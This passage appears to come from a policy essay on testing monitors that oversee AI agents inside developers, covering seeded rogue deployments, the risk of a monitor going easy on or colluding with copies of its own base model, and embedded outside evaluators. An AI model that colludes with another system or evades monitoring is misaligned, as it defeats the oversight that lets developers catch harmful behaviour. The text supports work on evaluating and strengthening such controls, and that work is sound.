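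Testing the capability claim requires seeded rogue deployments, preferably designed by people who did not build the monitors and who keep the designs secret from those who did. Creating 300 distinct attempts would take a lot of work, so a realistic test will probably support only a modest claim. If the monitors caught all of 30 attempts, for example, that would show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than about 10% of similar attempts.

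Developers often build monitors from their own internal models, which makes the monitors harder to trust. A monitor might be lenient towards an agent that shares its base model, or even deliberately let harmful behavior through. Evaluators could test for this by comparing how often the monitor catches harmful runs by copies of its own model with how often it catches equally obvious harmful runs by other models. If it caught 60% of the runs by copies and 90% of the others, the difference alone wouldn't show whether the cause was a shared blind spot or something closer to collusion, but either would be a good reason to use a different model. Equal rates would be less reassuring if the monitor could detect that it was being tested.

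In the first trial of embedded evaluation, six Apollo Research staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether such behaviour appears in evaluations or internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

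*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, sets out what such arrangements need to be credible. Evaluators should not belong to the company, do other significant business with it or accept payment that depends on their findings. They should have the same access as senior staff who do similar work, control over what they publish, and protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unwelcome result. The signatories also ask companies to host several evaluators and let them report their disagreements. Having several evaluators would be particularly useful for testing monitors, because two teams are likely to think of different failures to seed.

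Apollo develops its own monitors, which gives it relevant skill but may also lead it to test for the failures its methods are good at finding. This is another argument for having more than one evaluator.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that outside assessments cover the monitoring of internal agents, run continuously, and produce detailed public reports at least quarterly. Continuity is important because coverage can change with each new model version, and a four-month visit may span several versions. It makes sense for the company to run the routine tests after every update, and for outsiders to choose some of the seeded failures, keep them secret until the test is over, and publish how many led to an alarm and a response.
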